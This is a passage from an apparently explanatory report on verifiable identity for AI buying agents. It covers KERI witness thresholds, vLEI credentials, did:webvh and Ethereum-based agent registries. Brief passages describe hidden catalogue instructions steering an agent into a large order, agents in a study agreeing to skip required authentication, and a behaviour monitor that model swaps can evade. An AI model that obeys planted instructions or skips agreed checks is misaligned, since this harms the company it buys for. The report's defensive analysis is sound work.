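Two options in the inception event are important for agents. The first, Do-Not-Delegate, prevents an agent from delegating to further identifiers. Without it, an agent that holds its own keys can delegate without asking A, and so could create sub-agents that appear to act under A's authority. A can set this option when it approves the agent's identifier. The second, Delegate-Is-Delegator, is set in Ean's event and means relying parties should treat Fay as equivalent to Ean. It is meant for spreading one signer's work over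 many machines. A should leave it off if it wants B to treat the forty copies as distinct.

The arrangement requires B to fetch and check two logs for each order, and A to be available whenever an agent needs new keys. A must also check what it approves, because software that automatically anchors every rotation an agent requests will also anchor one requested by a thief who has the agent's keys. For an agent that runs for ten minutes, A can leave the list of next keys empty. The identifier then allows no key changes, and A abandons it when the task is done.

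### Who is behind the identifier

B can now be confident that one party controls EPR7…vhmB, but it still doesn't know whether that party is Company A. If the two companies have a purchasing contract, A can write its main identifier into it. If they are strangers, B needs someone to vouch that the identifier belongs to A.

The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) does this for companies. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, founded GLEIF in 2014 to run the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) system. LEIs are the company codes that operators can also add to an ANS registration. An LEI points to a public record but contains no keys, so anyone can quote A's LEI. The verifiable LEI, or vLEI, is a signed credential that connects an LEI to a KERI identifier.

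GLEIF has arranged the vLEI system as a hierarchy:

1. GLEIF controls a root identifier.
2. Under the root it has delegated identifiers for its dealings with others.
3. From one of these it delegates an identifier to each qualified issuer, a firm that it has approved to issue vLEIs.
4. The issuer checks Company A and signs a credential with A's LEI and A's KERI identifier.
5. Further credentials can connect a person and a role to A, such as its chief financial officer.

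The delegation stops at the issuer. A's own identifier is independent, so A can change its keys without asking GLEIF. To check A's credential, B verifies the issuer's signature, finds the approval of the issuer's keys in GLEIF's log and follows the approvals up to the root. This identifies a registered company that B can sue. McConvey (2026) reports in *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* that GLEIF has also published a paper on vLEIs for agents that make payments.

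All of this depends on B having the right root identifier. An impostor could set up his own root, with fake issuers below it and a fake credential for Company A, and every signature would be valid.

GLEIF's *verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem Governance Framework v4.0 Technical Requirements Part 1* (2026) requires GLEIF to publish the web address of the root's log, which includes the root identifier, on ten of its own servers, from Helsinki to Sydney. The servers must have HTTPS certificates with extended validation. The address must also appear on the issuers' websites, in a public GitHub repository, and on LinkedIn and X.

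B therefore gets the root identifier from websites, which it trusts because certificate authorities have vouched for them. GLEIF's presentation *Expanding the verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem* (2025) lists "No reliance on web 'security'" among the vLEI's advantages. That is wrong for the first contact but accurate once B has stored the correct root identifier, since B can check everything after that with hashes and signatures.

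Publishing the root identifier in many places makes an attack harder. If B compares GLEIF's site with GitHub and LinkedIn, an attacker who has broken into only one of them will fail. An attacker who controls both B's internet connection and a CA that B trusts could in principle fake all three. B can avoid the web by getting the root identifier on paper or with its software, but browsers also get their CA roots with their software.

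### How far this differs from a certificate authority

To connect a key to a company, a vLEI issuer does the same work as a CA that sells extended validation certificates. The objection in KERI that a CA merely asserts the link between a name and a key applies equally to the issuer's link between a company and an identifier. Some issuers are also CAs. The six that joined in 2025 include the China Financial Certification Authority and the Shanghai Electronic Certification Authority, according to GLEIF's *Annual Report 2025*.

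A dishonest or careless issuer can also vouch for the wrong party. GLEIF requires issuers to monitor their own registries for false credentials, which helps if an intruder has stolen an issuer's keys but not if the issuer is dishonest. Certificate Transparency, by contrast, lets A search the public logs for certificates it never requested.

The main difference, as Reece pointed out, is that with a key history B needs outside assurance only at first contact. A vLEI contains A's identifier, not its current key, so A can rotate its keys every month and keep the same credential. If A later denies that an old key was its own, B can show an unbroken series of signed events from the inception event to that key.

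GLEIF can also change the root's keys without sending B a new root, because the root identifier stays the same. When a CA replaces its root key, someone has to update B's trust store.

The number of roots also differs. On the web, any CA in B's trust store can certify a key for company-a.example. B would accept a vLEI only if it leads to GLEIF's root, so an unrelated CA in another country cannot interfere, but B also cannot switch to a competitor if it loses confidence in GLEIF. If thieves captured the root's next keys, GLEIF would have to abandon the identifier and create a new one because, according to GLEIF's rules, KERI cannot recover an undelegated identifier in that situation.

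A vLEI is slightly more useful than an ordinary certificate to a company that deals with A once. It helps more when someone has to prove, years later, which keys A controlled.

### How mature KERI is

KERI has a detailed public specification and working software. Trust over IP's *KERI specification* has reached version 1.1. The protocol is numbered separately from the document; for example, the examples in version 1.0 of the document are marked as protocol version 2.0. GLEIF gives itself and its issuers 12 months to adopt a newly approved version and requires them to support older ones for 18 months.

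GLEIF recommends the programs KERIpy, KERIA and SignifyTS. An issuer that wants to use other software must show that it is compatible and get GLEIF's approval. This reduces the risk that two programs interpret a log differently, but one serious bug could affect most issuers at once.

GLEIF issued the first vLEIs with its annual report for 2021, as a demonstration before the official root existed, and later revoked them. The project directory Web of Trust's *GLEIF* dates the launch of the vLEI to 2022, with the US company Provenant as the first issuer. By November 2025 there were eight issuers, six in Asia, and 17 more organizations were in line, according to GLEIF. The Shanghai authority had joined a month earlier, according to Mondo Visione's *GLEIF Confirms The Shanghai Electronic Certification Authority* (2025). Asset Servicing Times' *GLEIF qualifies TrustAsia as vLEI Issuer* reports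 that TrustAsia qualified in October 2026 and plans to explore vLEIs for signed PDFs and for labels that show where digital content came from.

It is harder to tell how many companies use vLEIs. In GLEIF's 2025 annual report, the chair counts nearly 3 million active LEIs, but neither the chair nor the chief executive gives a number for vLEIs. They mention 110 entries to GLEIF's first vLEI hackathons, which indicate developer interest more than business use. In telephony, Provenant uses vLEIs to verify which company is calling.

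The security arguments in the specification come from KERI's own designers. The specification's author is Samuel Smith of the company Prosapien, and its editor, Kevin Griffin, works for GLEIF, which depends on the protocol. Some of the arguments are easy to check, such as the claim that a thief cannot sign a rotation without the next keys. Others need more support. For example, the section on witnesses states that "it can be shown" that a suitable threshold allows at most one agreed version of an event, but that section gives no proof.

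GLEIF goes further than the specification when it calls vLEIs "post-quantum proof" in its presentation. The hashes protect the next keys against a quantum computer, but GLEIF's rules allow current keys to be Ed25519 or ECDSA keys, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. Trust over IP acknowledges that an attacker with such a computer could forge interaction events, and describes a special rotation that the owner would have to use to replace the broken keys.

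## How many witnesses, and how many must sign

Company A decides how many witnesses its buying agent's log has (*N*) and how many of them must sign each event (*M*). These numbers determine whether A could show supplier B one history and an auditor another, and whether A can still replace a stolen key while some witnesses are offline. The KERI specification omits the derivation, which is in an older white paper by the same designer, *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI) Design* (Smith, 2019).

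### One round of signatures

In KERI's Algorithm for Witness Agreement (KAWA), A sends each event to all *N* of its witnesses, and each honest witness signs only the first valid version it receives. The event counts once it has *M* signed receipts. Witnesses can also forward receipts to each other instead of waiting for A to pass them on, which is faster but takes on the order of *N* log *N* messages instead of at most 2*N*.

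One round of signatures is enough because the witnesses don't have to agree on the order of events. Only A can write to A's log, and A has already numbered the events. Servers that share a ledger receive entries from many people in different orders, and usually need several rounds to agree on a single order.

Smith adds that key events differ from payments. If an account holds 100 euros and its owner signs two payments of 80 euros, only one can go through, so someone has to decide which came first. A statement that key X controls an identifier from position 7 onward doesn't use anything up, so it doesn't matter whether A wrote it before or after an event in another company's log.

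This reasoning works for keys but not for everything a company may want to control. Suppose A's forty buying agents share a monthly budget of 100,000 euros, and each has its own log. If two agents place orders that together exceed the budget, their logs don't show which order came second. A would need a shared counter that every agent checks before it buys.

### Why two groups of witnesses must overlap

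Suppose A is dishonest and prepares two versions of event 7. Version X keeps the agent's key in force, and version Y replaces it. A wants B to accept X and the auditor to accept Y. With four witnesses and a threshold of two, A can send X to two witnesses and Y to the other two, and all four will sign in good faith.

A higher threshold forces the two groups to share members. The two versions need 2*M* receipts between them, but there are only *N* witnesses, so at least 2*M* − *N* witnesses must sign both. An honest witness never does that. Let *F* be the largest number of witnesses that may be faulty, meaning dishonest or unresponsive. If the overlap is at least *F* + 1, it contains an honest witness, and the two versions cannot both reach the threshold:

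2*M* − *N* ≥ *F* + 1, which gives *M* ≥ (*N* + *F* + 1)/2

The threshold can also be too high. Faulty witnesses may not answer, so A can only count on *N* − *F* receipts. The two limits together are:

(*N* + *F* + 1)/2 ≤ *M* ≤ *N* − *F*

The left side exceeds the right unless *N* ≥ 3*F* + 1, so A needs at least four witnesses to allow for one that is faulty, and at least seven to allow for two.

| Threshold | Faulty witnesses allowed (*F*) | Smallest overlap (2*M* − *N*) | Double-signers it withstands | Silent witnesses it withstands |
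|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 of 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 of 10 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Smith's *F* covers both kinds of fault because a dishonest witness can also choose to stay silent. The last two columns count them separately. When 4 of 5 witnesses must sign, two dishonest witnesses cannot create a second history, but they can halt the log by refusing to sign. With six witnesses, A can choose a threshold of 4, which withstands one double-signer and two silent witnesses, or 5, which withstands three double-signers and one silent witness.

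A simple majority of witnesses is too low a threshold. If 3 of 5 must sign, two groups of signers may share only one witness, so two conflicting histories can both get enough signatures if that one witness signs both.

The rule guarantees at most one accepted version, and there may be none. If 3 of 4 witnesses must sign, a dishonest A could send X to two witnesses and Y to the other two, and neither version would get a third receipt. An honest company could do this by accident if two of its servers each submitted a different event 7. Trust over IP lets one rotation displace another only if the identifier is delegated, so two competing rotations could leave A's main identifier permanently stuck. A should let only one machine send events to the witnesses.

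If B could rely on A's honesty, fewer witnesses would be enough. An honest A produces only one version, so *M* only has to exceed *F* to ensure that at least one honest witness has a copy. That requires *N* ≥ 2*F* + 1, so 2 of 3 would allow for one faulty witness. *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement* (Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen, 2012) gives the same two limits for a related problem, in which *n* computers must agree on a value although *f* of them are faulty. Agreement requires *n* > 3*f* if the faulty computers can tell different computers different things, and *n* > 2*f* is sufficient if they cannot. B should assume that there may be two signed versions of an event, since even if A is honest, a thief with A's current keys could sign both.

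### Thresholds that fall short

The current specification has a looser condition than the white paper. Trust over IP writes that some threshold below *N* guarantees at most one agreed version if up to *N* − *M* witnesses are unavailable and fewer than *M* are dishonest.

When 3 of 4 witnesses must sign, requiring *F* < *M* still permits two dishonest witnesses. They can sign both versions of an event, X and Y, while one honest witness signs X and the other signs Y, so both versions have three receipts. Keeping *F* below *M* ensures that every accepted event has at least one honest signature, but the honest signatures on X and Y can come from different witnesses. If *F* may be as high as *M* − 1, the overlap rule becomes 2*M* − *N* ≥ *M*, which requires every witness to sign.

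According to WebOfTrust, the open-source project behind KERIpy, the program's "ample" function computes a sufficient majority for a witness pool of a given size. However, the project's glossary entry, *threshold of accountable duplicity*, gives the rule as *M* ≥ *N* − *F*, which reverses the white paper's upper limit. A company that allowed for two faulty witnesses out of seven and followed the glossary could choose 7 of 7, and one offline server would halt its log.

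B doesn't have to accept A's threshold. Smith distinguishes the threshold at which A accepts responsibility for an event from the one at which a relying party accepts the event. If A has set 3 of 5, B can insist on four receipts. An auditor who accepts three could still receive another version, but the two groups of witnesses would now overlap by at least 4 + 3 − 5 = 2, so A would need two witnesses, rather than one, to sign both versions.

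### Replacing the witnesses

The overlap argument assumes that both versions use the same list of witnesses, but a rotation event can change the list. If A is dishonest, it could write two rotations for the same position, one that keeps its five witnesses and one that names five new ones. Each version could then collect four receipts without any witness signing both.

Smith proposes requiring receipts from the old witness list as well as the new one. With a threshold of 4 of 5, both rotations would then need four of the same five old witnesses, so the two sets would overlap again. The white paper makes this optional, and B can impose it on its own. But A can then no longer replace its witnesses once too many of the old ones have disappeared or turned dishonest. For delegated identifiers, Trust over IP advises the delegator not to approve a rotation automatically if it changes as many witnesses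 as the old threshold.

### Availability, and why independence is doubtful

When too few witnesses respond, B can still check past orders, and the agent can keep signing new ones. But A cannot add a rotation that B will accept, which is a serious problem if a thief has the agent's key.

If each witness is up with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least *M* of *N* are up is the sum of C(*N*, *k*) *pᵏ*(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ for *k* from *M* to *N*, where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* witnesses. For 3 of 4 with *p* = 0.99, this is 0.99⁴ + 4 × 0.99³ × 0.01, or about 99.94 percent. It is about 99.90 percent for 4 of 5 and 99.997 percent for 5 of 7. Over a year, A would be unable to change keys for about five hours, nine hours and 18 minutes respectively. Moving from 3 of 4 to 4 of 5 makes the log slightly less available, because four witnesses must respond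 instead of three, but it lets the log withstand a second double-signer.

These figures depend heavily on witnesses failing independently. If all seven witnesses in a 5-of-7 pool run at one cloud provider, and the whole provider is down 0.1 percent of the time, the pool's expected downtime rises from 18 minutes a year to about nine hours. Adding more witnesses at the same provider would hardly help.

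Shared weaknesses matter even more for break-ins. If an intruder has a 1 percent chance of taking over each of five witnesses in a given year, and the break-ins are independent, the chance that he takes over three or more is about 1 in 100,000. If the same administrator password opens all five, the chance is 1 in 100.

Witnesses are likely to share weaknesses. GLEIF's test network in 2025 had five witnesses, all under the domain testnet.gleif.org, which was reasonable for a test. *Witness Pool*, GLEIF's guide to the network (Bull, 2025), also describes normal practice, in which wallet vendors usually supply witnesses with their software and a team may run all of the infrastructure itself. Witnesses from one vendor probably share staff, suppliers and program code.

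Running different programs reduces the risk from a shared bug but doesn't eliminate it. did:webvh, a system comparable to KERI, has implementations in several programming languages. *Significant Donations from DID:Webvh Community* (Caballero and Curran) reports that a search with Anthropic's Mythos model found 40 vulnerabilities across all the implementations the Decentralized Identity Foundation maintains. Developers have fixed them all. The foundation also clarified the specification's wording, which suggests that unclear passages had misled some programmers.

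Smith suggests running several copies of each witness to withstand attacks that flood servers with traffic. With a threshold of 5 of 7 and ten copies of each witness, an attacker has to disable 30 servers (all ten copies of three witnesses). But each copy needs the witness's private key, which gives an attacker more places to steal it from. The copies must also share a record of what they have signed, or two copies of an honest witness could sign conflicting versions.

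### GLEIF's rules for witness pools

GLEIF turned some of these concerns into rules for itself and its vLEI issuers. The March 2026 version of the rules requires at least five witnesses and a threshold that satisfies KAWA. No single hosting provider, continent or political jurisdiction may have enough witnesses to meet the threshold.

With five witnesses the threshold is four, so three may be in the same country. Suppose a court or an intelligence service there can force their operators to cooperate, and the controller of the identifier is dishonest. The three witnesses sign two conflicting histories, X and Y, while an honest fourth witness signs X and an honest fifth signs Y. Both histories then have four receipts and satisfy every rule. If the three witnesses shut down instead, only two remain and the log halts.

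The limit prevents one host from supplying all the receipts an event needs. It still allows one host to hold three of five witnesses, although according to GLEIF's note on the rule, no single host can hold a majority. Larger pools have the same weakness. When five of seven witnesses must sign, the rule permits four at one host, and three are enough to split the log or halt it.

A limit of *F* witnesses per host and per jurisdiction would work better. A 4-of-5 pool would then need five hosts and five jurisdictions, while 5-of-7 and 7-of-10 pools would need four of each. Four or five jurisdictions are not hard to find, but the same limit per continent would be difficult to meet.

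GLEIF's rules for the pools also don't limit how many witnesses one company may operate. An issuer could run all five itself, on rented servers in several countries. Using several locations protects against a fire or a local power cut, but the same employees could still make all five sign twice. When more than *F* witnesses are dishonest, B has to rely on its watchers or other outside copies of the log.

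### Signing keys and watchers have their own thresholds

A thief with enough of A's private keys can usually get receipts too, because witnesses do not decide whether A was right to change a key. A signing threshold, like the two of three keys in Ean's log, makes it harder to steal enough keys. GLEIF requires vLEI issuers to have at least three signers, two of whom must sign, and to store the keys in different places.

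WebOfTrust also recommends the "ample" calculation for groups of key holders, to prevent accidental lockouts. If 2 of 4 employees must sign, for example, two pairs could sign different events for the same position without knowing about each other. If 2 of 3 must sign, at least one person would have to sign both events, and would probably notice.

Witnesses can add some protection against stolen keys if they require a separate login. GLEIF recommends that a witness sign an event only after multi-factor authentication, such as a code from a second device. If four of A's five witnesses must sign, a thief who has A's keys also has to get past the login at four witnesses. This is practical for rotations, which are rare, but it would be a nuisance for an agent that anchors every order in its log, because each anchoring event needs receipts.

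Watchers work for B, so B sets their threshold. GLEIF suggests that B use three watchers and accept an event only if two agree. For larger pools, it suggests the KAWA rule. The threshold is partly meant to catch tampering with B's own software. If an intruder alters one of three watchers to report bad signatures as valid, the other two will outvote it.

However, a single watcher can prove equivocation by producing a conflicting version of event 7 with valid signatures and enough receipts. B can check the signatures itself, so it should not take a vote, even if the other two watchers have never seen that version.

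### Witnesses in did:webvh

With did:webvh, A publishes an identifier's history as a log file on its own website. Like KERI, it has hash-linked entries, pre-rotation and optional witnesses. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *The did:webvh DID Method* lets A choose any threshold from 1 to the number of witnesses. B's software counts each witness once, even if it signs more than once, but no rule requires a threshold high enough that any two groups of witnesses meeting it must overlap. The foundation leaves the choice of witnesses, and what their approval means, to whoever governs a particular network.

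Published examples use different numbers of witnesses and thresholds. One in the specification requires 2 of 3 witnesses to sign, so a single witness that signs two conflicting histories could be enough for both to be accepted. An example for a did:webvh server from the Decentralized Identity Foundation has only one witness, which must sign. A performance test in *Why did:webvh Should Keep the witness.json File*, meant to resemble ten years of use at a large company, requires 3 of 4, which satisfies the KAWA rule.

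Witnesses in did:webvh also check less than KERI's do. Each one verifies that a proposed entry correctly follows the log A has already published, but the listed steps don't require it to refuse a second proposal for the same position before A publishes either one. A witness could therefore follow all the steps and still approve two versions, and then even a large overlap wouldn't help. A network's operators can fix this by adopting KERI's first-seen rule.

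did:webvh is stricter than KERI about changing witnesses. A new witness list takes effect only after A has published the entry that contains it, so the old witnesses have to approve their replacement. KERI's white paper makes that protection optional.

An earlier draft of did:webvh let A give some witnesses more weight than others, but the working group decided in February 2025 to remove the weights. Its notes, Decentralized Identity Foundation's *did:webvh DID Method Work Item Rolling Agenda*, mention that KERI weights witnesses equally, which gives attackers no reason to target a particular one.

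### Settings for Company A

Three of A's identifiers show how the numbers might work in practice.

| Identifier | Witness threshold | Signing threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that buys office supplies, created for one task | No witnesses | 1 of 1 |
| A's main identifier | 5 of 7, each with a different operator | 2 of 3 |
| Payment agent | 4 of 5, each with a different operator | 2 of 3 |

The office-supplies agent has a delegated identifier and never changes its key, so its log has one event, which nobody can alter without changing the identifier. A's approval is in the main log, which has witnesses. If the agent runs for months and needs new keys, signatures from three of four witnesses are enough, and all of A's low-value agents can use the same four.

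The main identifier approves all the others and has to last for years, during which some witness operators will go out of business. If five of seven witnesses must sign, A can lose two and still collect enough receipts from the other five to replace them, even if B insists on approval from the old list. Separate operators matter more than extra servers. If A can find only four operators it trusts, requiring three of four witnesses to sign protects against one bad operator as well as spreading seven witnesses across the same four would. A should keep the three current keys in different places and the three next keys somewhere else, because a thief who gets two of the next keys can take the identifier permanently.

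For the payment agent, requiring 4 of 5 witnesses to sign withstands two double-signers, the same number as 5 of 7, with fewer operators to find and pay. It is less available than 5 of 7, but if the witnesses are independent, the chance that too few are available for an urgent key change is about 1 in 1,000. A can also approve a replacement from the main identifier if someone steals the agent's next keys.

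The signing threshold matters more here than the number of witnesses, because witnesses receive key events but not payments. The agent's machine can hold one key, a separate approval service can hold another, and A can keep the third offline as a spare. The approval service checks the payee and the amount before it signs. If hidden instructions in a catalogue cause the agent to order 40,000 euros' worth of goods, the witnesses will not stop the order, but the approval service has a chance to refuse it.

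## How blockchains record agent identities

Company A can also record its buying agent's public key on a blockchain, where anyone can read it. Supplier B and an auditor who look up the entry find the same key, without having to locate A's witnesses or compare copies. But A pays a fee for each update, and B has to rely on the blockchain's operators and some less visible parties.

### Identifiers, documents and credentials

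Most of these systems use decentralized identifiers (DIDs), a format from the web standards body W3C. In did:ethr:0x742d…, for example, "ethr" names the method, the rules for creating, changing and looking up the identifier. The did:webvh method uses a log file on A's website instead of a blockchain.

A lookup returns a DID document, a short file that lists public keys and usually a network address. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for an AI agent with two keys. The administrative key can change the document, and the operational key signs the agent's everyday messages. If the administrative key is stored elsewhere, a thief who breaks into the agent's machine gets only the operational key.

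The document does not prove that the agent belongs to Company A. For that, B needs a verifiable credential, which is an issuer's signed statement about a DID. The vLEI serves the same purpose for KERI identifiers.

In AgentDID, B sends the agent a random number. The agent signs the number together with its credentials and returns them. B looks up the agent's DID and checks the signature with the operational key. For each credential, B then checks the issuer's signature, the expiry date, that the credential is about this agent, and that the issuer is on B's list of trusted issuers. As with mutual TLS, B then knows who is connecting but still needs a signature on the order itself.

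### Registering and changing a key with did:ethr

AgentDID's test system uses did:ethr, which works on Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs called smart contracts. Ethereum derives an account's address from a public key, and A gets a DID by putting "did:ethr:" in front of such an address. This costs nothing and requires no transaction. The key behind the address controls the DID until an entry on the blockchain changes this.

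A sends changes to the ERC-1056 registry contract. To give the agent its own signing key, A submits the new public key and an expiry time. To replace the controlling key, A submits the new controlling key's address. The contract accepts either change only if the transaction is signed with the current controlling key. It then records an event that includes the number of the block containing the previous change.

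To look up the DID, B's software queries the contract for the block with the latest change. It follows the block numbers back to the first change and builds the DID document from the events. If there are no events, it uses the original key. B can also use this history to see which keys were valid when the agent signed an order in March.

did:ethr has no equivalent of KERI's pre-rotation, so a thief who gets the controlling key can immediately replace it with his own. A can reduce this risk by giving control to a contract that requires several signatures.

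### ERC-8004, a registry for AI agents

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a proposed Ethereum standard for AI agents, first described a registry that linked each agent's number to a web domain and an Ethereum address. In the version that developers later deployed, each agent is represented by a transferable token (an NFT). An agent's full identifier consists of the blockchain's number, the registry's address and the agent's number.

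Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* (2026) describes how the deployed registry works. A calls the contract's register function, and the contract creates a token, gives it the next free number and makes A's address its owner. A can also supply the web address of a registration file, which gives the agent's name, description and services. The file is usually stored outside the blockchain. If A hosts it on an ordinary web server, A can change the contents without leaving a trace on the blockchain, so B should save a copy.

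The registry also stores an "agent wallet", the address whose key signs for the agent. This is initially the owner's address. To change it, the owner submits a new address with a signature from that address's key, which proves that the key's holder agrees. B should check the agent's signatures against the wallet, not the owner's address. If the wallet entry is empty, no key can currently sign for the agent.

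When A transfers the token to another company, the contract clears the wallet entry so that A's old signing key stops working. The agent keeps its number and history. B has to find out who owned the token on the day of the order, because the current owner may have bought it since.

The registry went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, according to Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, a study of its use on three blockchains up to May 13. ERC-8004 was still a draft in May, as Quicknode notes, but one software library, Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.1*, lists deployments on 16 live networks. Xiong and colleagues found 173,473 registrations, most of which led nowhere:

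| Blockchain | Registrations | No address for a registration file | Valid file with at least one service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 53% | 3% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 9% | 4% |
| Base | 50,985 | 37% | 15% |

That leaves about 12,000 agents, or 7 percent, that a stranger could try to contact. On Ethereum, 1 percent of the owners held 58.5 percent of the agents. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) reports 238,206 registrations on BNB Smart Chain, or 61.61 percent of those it counted, which implies a total of about 387,000. Its figure for Ethereum is lower than that of Xiong and colleagues, so the two studies evidently counted differently.

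ERC-8004 also specifies a registry for customer ratings and one for independent checks of an agent's work. Xiong and colleagues found no live deployment of the second, and Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* lists only the identity and ratings registries. The ratings are close to worthless as evidence. Anyone except the agent's owner or authorized operators can submit one, and at least 98.7 percent of the ratings on each blockchain came with no proof of a payment or a task. A single rating is enough to lift the typical agent's average above 90 out of 100, and it costs 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. That low price is a problem even if every reviewer is honest. On Base, 90.6 percent of reviewers had accounts first funded from a shared source. The study treats this as a sign of coordination, but strangers who withdrew money from the same exchange could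 also share a source.

### How many validators it takes to break the record

Ethereum's validators lock up ether, the network's currency, as a deposit called a stake, and each validator's vote counts in proportion to its stake. A block becomes final, meaning that the network will not replace it, after validators with two thirds of the total stake have voted for it in two successive rounds.

The overlap argument for witnesses also applies here. Two conflicting final histories would each need two thirds of the stake, so validators holding at least one third of it must have voted for both. Their signatures prove this, and the protocol confiscates their deposits. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual assumption for such ledgers as *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1, where *f* of the *n* nodes may be faulty. This is the same bound as for KERI's witnesses.

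| Share of Ethereum's stake acting together | What it can do |
|---|---|
| More than one third | Stop blocks from becoming final |
| At least one third, if the honest validators are also split | Help finalize two conflicting histories and lose its deposits |
| More than half | Keep A's transactions out, and replace recent blocks that are not final |
| Two thirds | Finalize any history that follows the rules |

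If a third of the stake goes offline, Ethereum still adds blocks, but they don't become final until enough validators return or the protocol has reduced the offline validators' stake. Even validators who controlled all the stake could not forge A's signature, but they could keep a key change from being recorded.

Ethereum takes 13 to 19 minutes to make a block final. A voting round lasts 32 slots of 12 seconds each, and a block becomes final at the end of the second full round after its own, 64 to 96 slots later. Suppose A replaces its stolen key at 15:15. The change normally appears in a block within seconds but is not final until about 15:28 to 15:34. Ramil and colleagues assume that relying parties read only final entries. Under that rule, B would keep accepting the stolen key for up to 19 minutes. B would do better to stop accepting the old key as soon as any block contains the change,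 and to wait for finality before accepting a large order signed with the new one.

Bitcoin and other proof-of-work blockchains have no such finality. Computers compete to add blocks, and the network accepts the chain that took the most computing work. If an attacker has a share *q* of the computing power and is *z* blocks behind, the probability of ever catching up is (*q*/(1 − *q*))ᶻ when *q* is below one half. An attacker with more than half the power always catches up. For an attacker six blocks behind, or about an hour on Bitcoin, the probability is about 1 in 530,000 with 10 percent of the power and about 1 in 160 with 30 percent.

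Four fifths of the ERC-8004 registrations in the three-blockchain study are on BNB Smart Chain or Base, not Ethereum. BNB Smart Chain has only a few dozen active validators. On Base, the exchange company Coinbase decides the order of transactions before they go to Ethereum in batches. Both blockchains are cheaper and faster than Ethereum, but B then depends on far fewer parties than one would expect from Ethereum's many validators.

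### Upgrade keys, gateways and issuers

The owner of the ERC-8004 registry may be able to change its rules without corrupting any validators. The block explorer Mantlescan shows that the registry's address on the Mantle blockchain holds a proxy, a small contract that forwards every call to a second contract containing the rules. According to *Upgradeable Implementation*, a developer note in a copy of the registry's code, only the registry's owner can replace the second contract. This is useful for fixing bugs, but whoever holds the owner's key could also install rules that let them assign a new signing wallet to A's agent. The blockchain would record the upgrade and keep the old entries, so B could later prove what had happened, but only if someone was watching for upgrades. The did:ethr registry has no owner and no upgrade function.

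B also needs a way to read the blockchain. Running a computer that stores and checks the whole chain takes some effort, so most companies query a hosted gateway instead. Quicknode, whose guide explains the ERC-8004 registry, sells this service. Gateways usually return answers without proof, so a dishonest or hacked one could report a stolen key as still valid. This is the same problem as an outdated copy of a KERI log, and it can happen even when every validator is honest. B can query two unrelated gateways or use a light client, a program that checks each answer against hashes the validators have signed.

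Credential issuers remain as important as they were for certificates and vLEIs. In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025) distinguish a technical root of trust, the ledger, from an organizational one, the issuers. They don't settle how B should decide which issuers to trust, but they suggest adapting the European Union's official lists of trusted issuers. ERC-8004 doesn't require an issuer, so anyone can write "Company A" in a registration file. In the original draft, De Rossi and colleagues left it to users to check that an agent's domain belonged to it.

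### Tests of agents with on-chain identities

Xu and colleagues measured AgentDID on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network. They registered an identifier 100 times, adding an operational key each time. A registration took 15.37 seconds on average and used 58,238 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work. This would have cost just under 90 cents on the main network at the average gas and ether prices from December 2024 to November 2025. The cost in 2026 was probably lower, judging by the 5.5 cents that Xiong and colleagues report for a rating. A transaction can enter a block within 15 seconds, but finality takes much longer.

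Authentication took about 6.5 seconds, and Xu and colleagues attribute most of this to blockchain queries. Reading a blockchain doesn't require a new transaction, so querying a local copy could be much faster. The time hardly changed when the number of pairs of agents working at once rose from one to 50, but 50 pairs, the largest number they tried, is a small test for a system meant for millions of agents.

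AgentDID also tries to check what the agent is running. Before issuing a credential, the issuer sends the agent a prompt and looks for a hidden statistical watermark in the answer, which works only if the model's developer added one. Later, B can give the agent a small task, such as summarizing a text and computing its hash. An agent could pass by forwarding the task to a better agent and signing the result. The security proof assumes that the agent's controller and the issuers set up identities and credentials correctly, so it doesn't cover a company that registers its agent under false claims.

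The prototype by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues had two simulated organizations with two agents each and used a public test ledger run by the Canadian province of British Columbia. The researchers tested several OpenAI models, running each organization's internal procedure 100 times per model and the exchange between organizations 10 times. Ledger lookups and the programs' own computing together took less than 1 percent of the total time, because the language models ran the whole procedure and were much slower.

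GPT-4.1 almost always completed the exchange between organizations and one of the two internal procedures, but often failed at the other. Some agents forgot data they had received, and others misspelled a field in a credential, which made its signature invalid. In one run, an agent failed to authenticate itself, and both agents agreed to continue anyway, although their instructions required each to check the other. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but ordinary code can check a signature and cannot be persuaded to skip the check. The researchers plan to use such code to handle credentials.

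Ramil and colleagues present a formal model without an implementation. It combines a DID with a hash of the agent's AI model, measurements of the agent's behaviour and a signed, time-limited permission from its owner. The hash records which AI model the owner declared. A monitor compares the agent's current behaviour with its past behaviour to detect whether that model has been secretly replaced. In their example, an agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, and a deviation of more than 45 milliseconds raises an alarm. They acknowledge that the monitor would miss a replacement that stays within the limits.

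Their model also delays large transactions so that the owner has time to cancel them. In the example, a 50,000-dollar trade waits 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes. The delay must be longer than the time to finality, which is 20 blocks in the example. Ethereum needs 64 to 96 blocks, so the delay there would have to be more than 19 minutes. This requirement is usually stricter than necessary, because a smart contract reads the latest block and would normally detect a cancellation within seconds, but it matters if validators replace the block that contains the cancellation.

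They also expect registration fees to make mass registration "prohibitively expensive", but experience with ERC-8004 suggests otherwise. On Base, one platform's account received 6,975 agent identities and passed nearly all of them on to other addresses.

### When one shared order is worth the price

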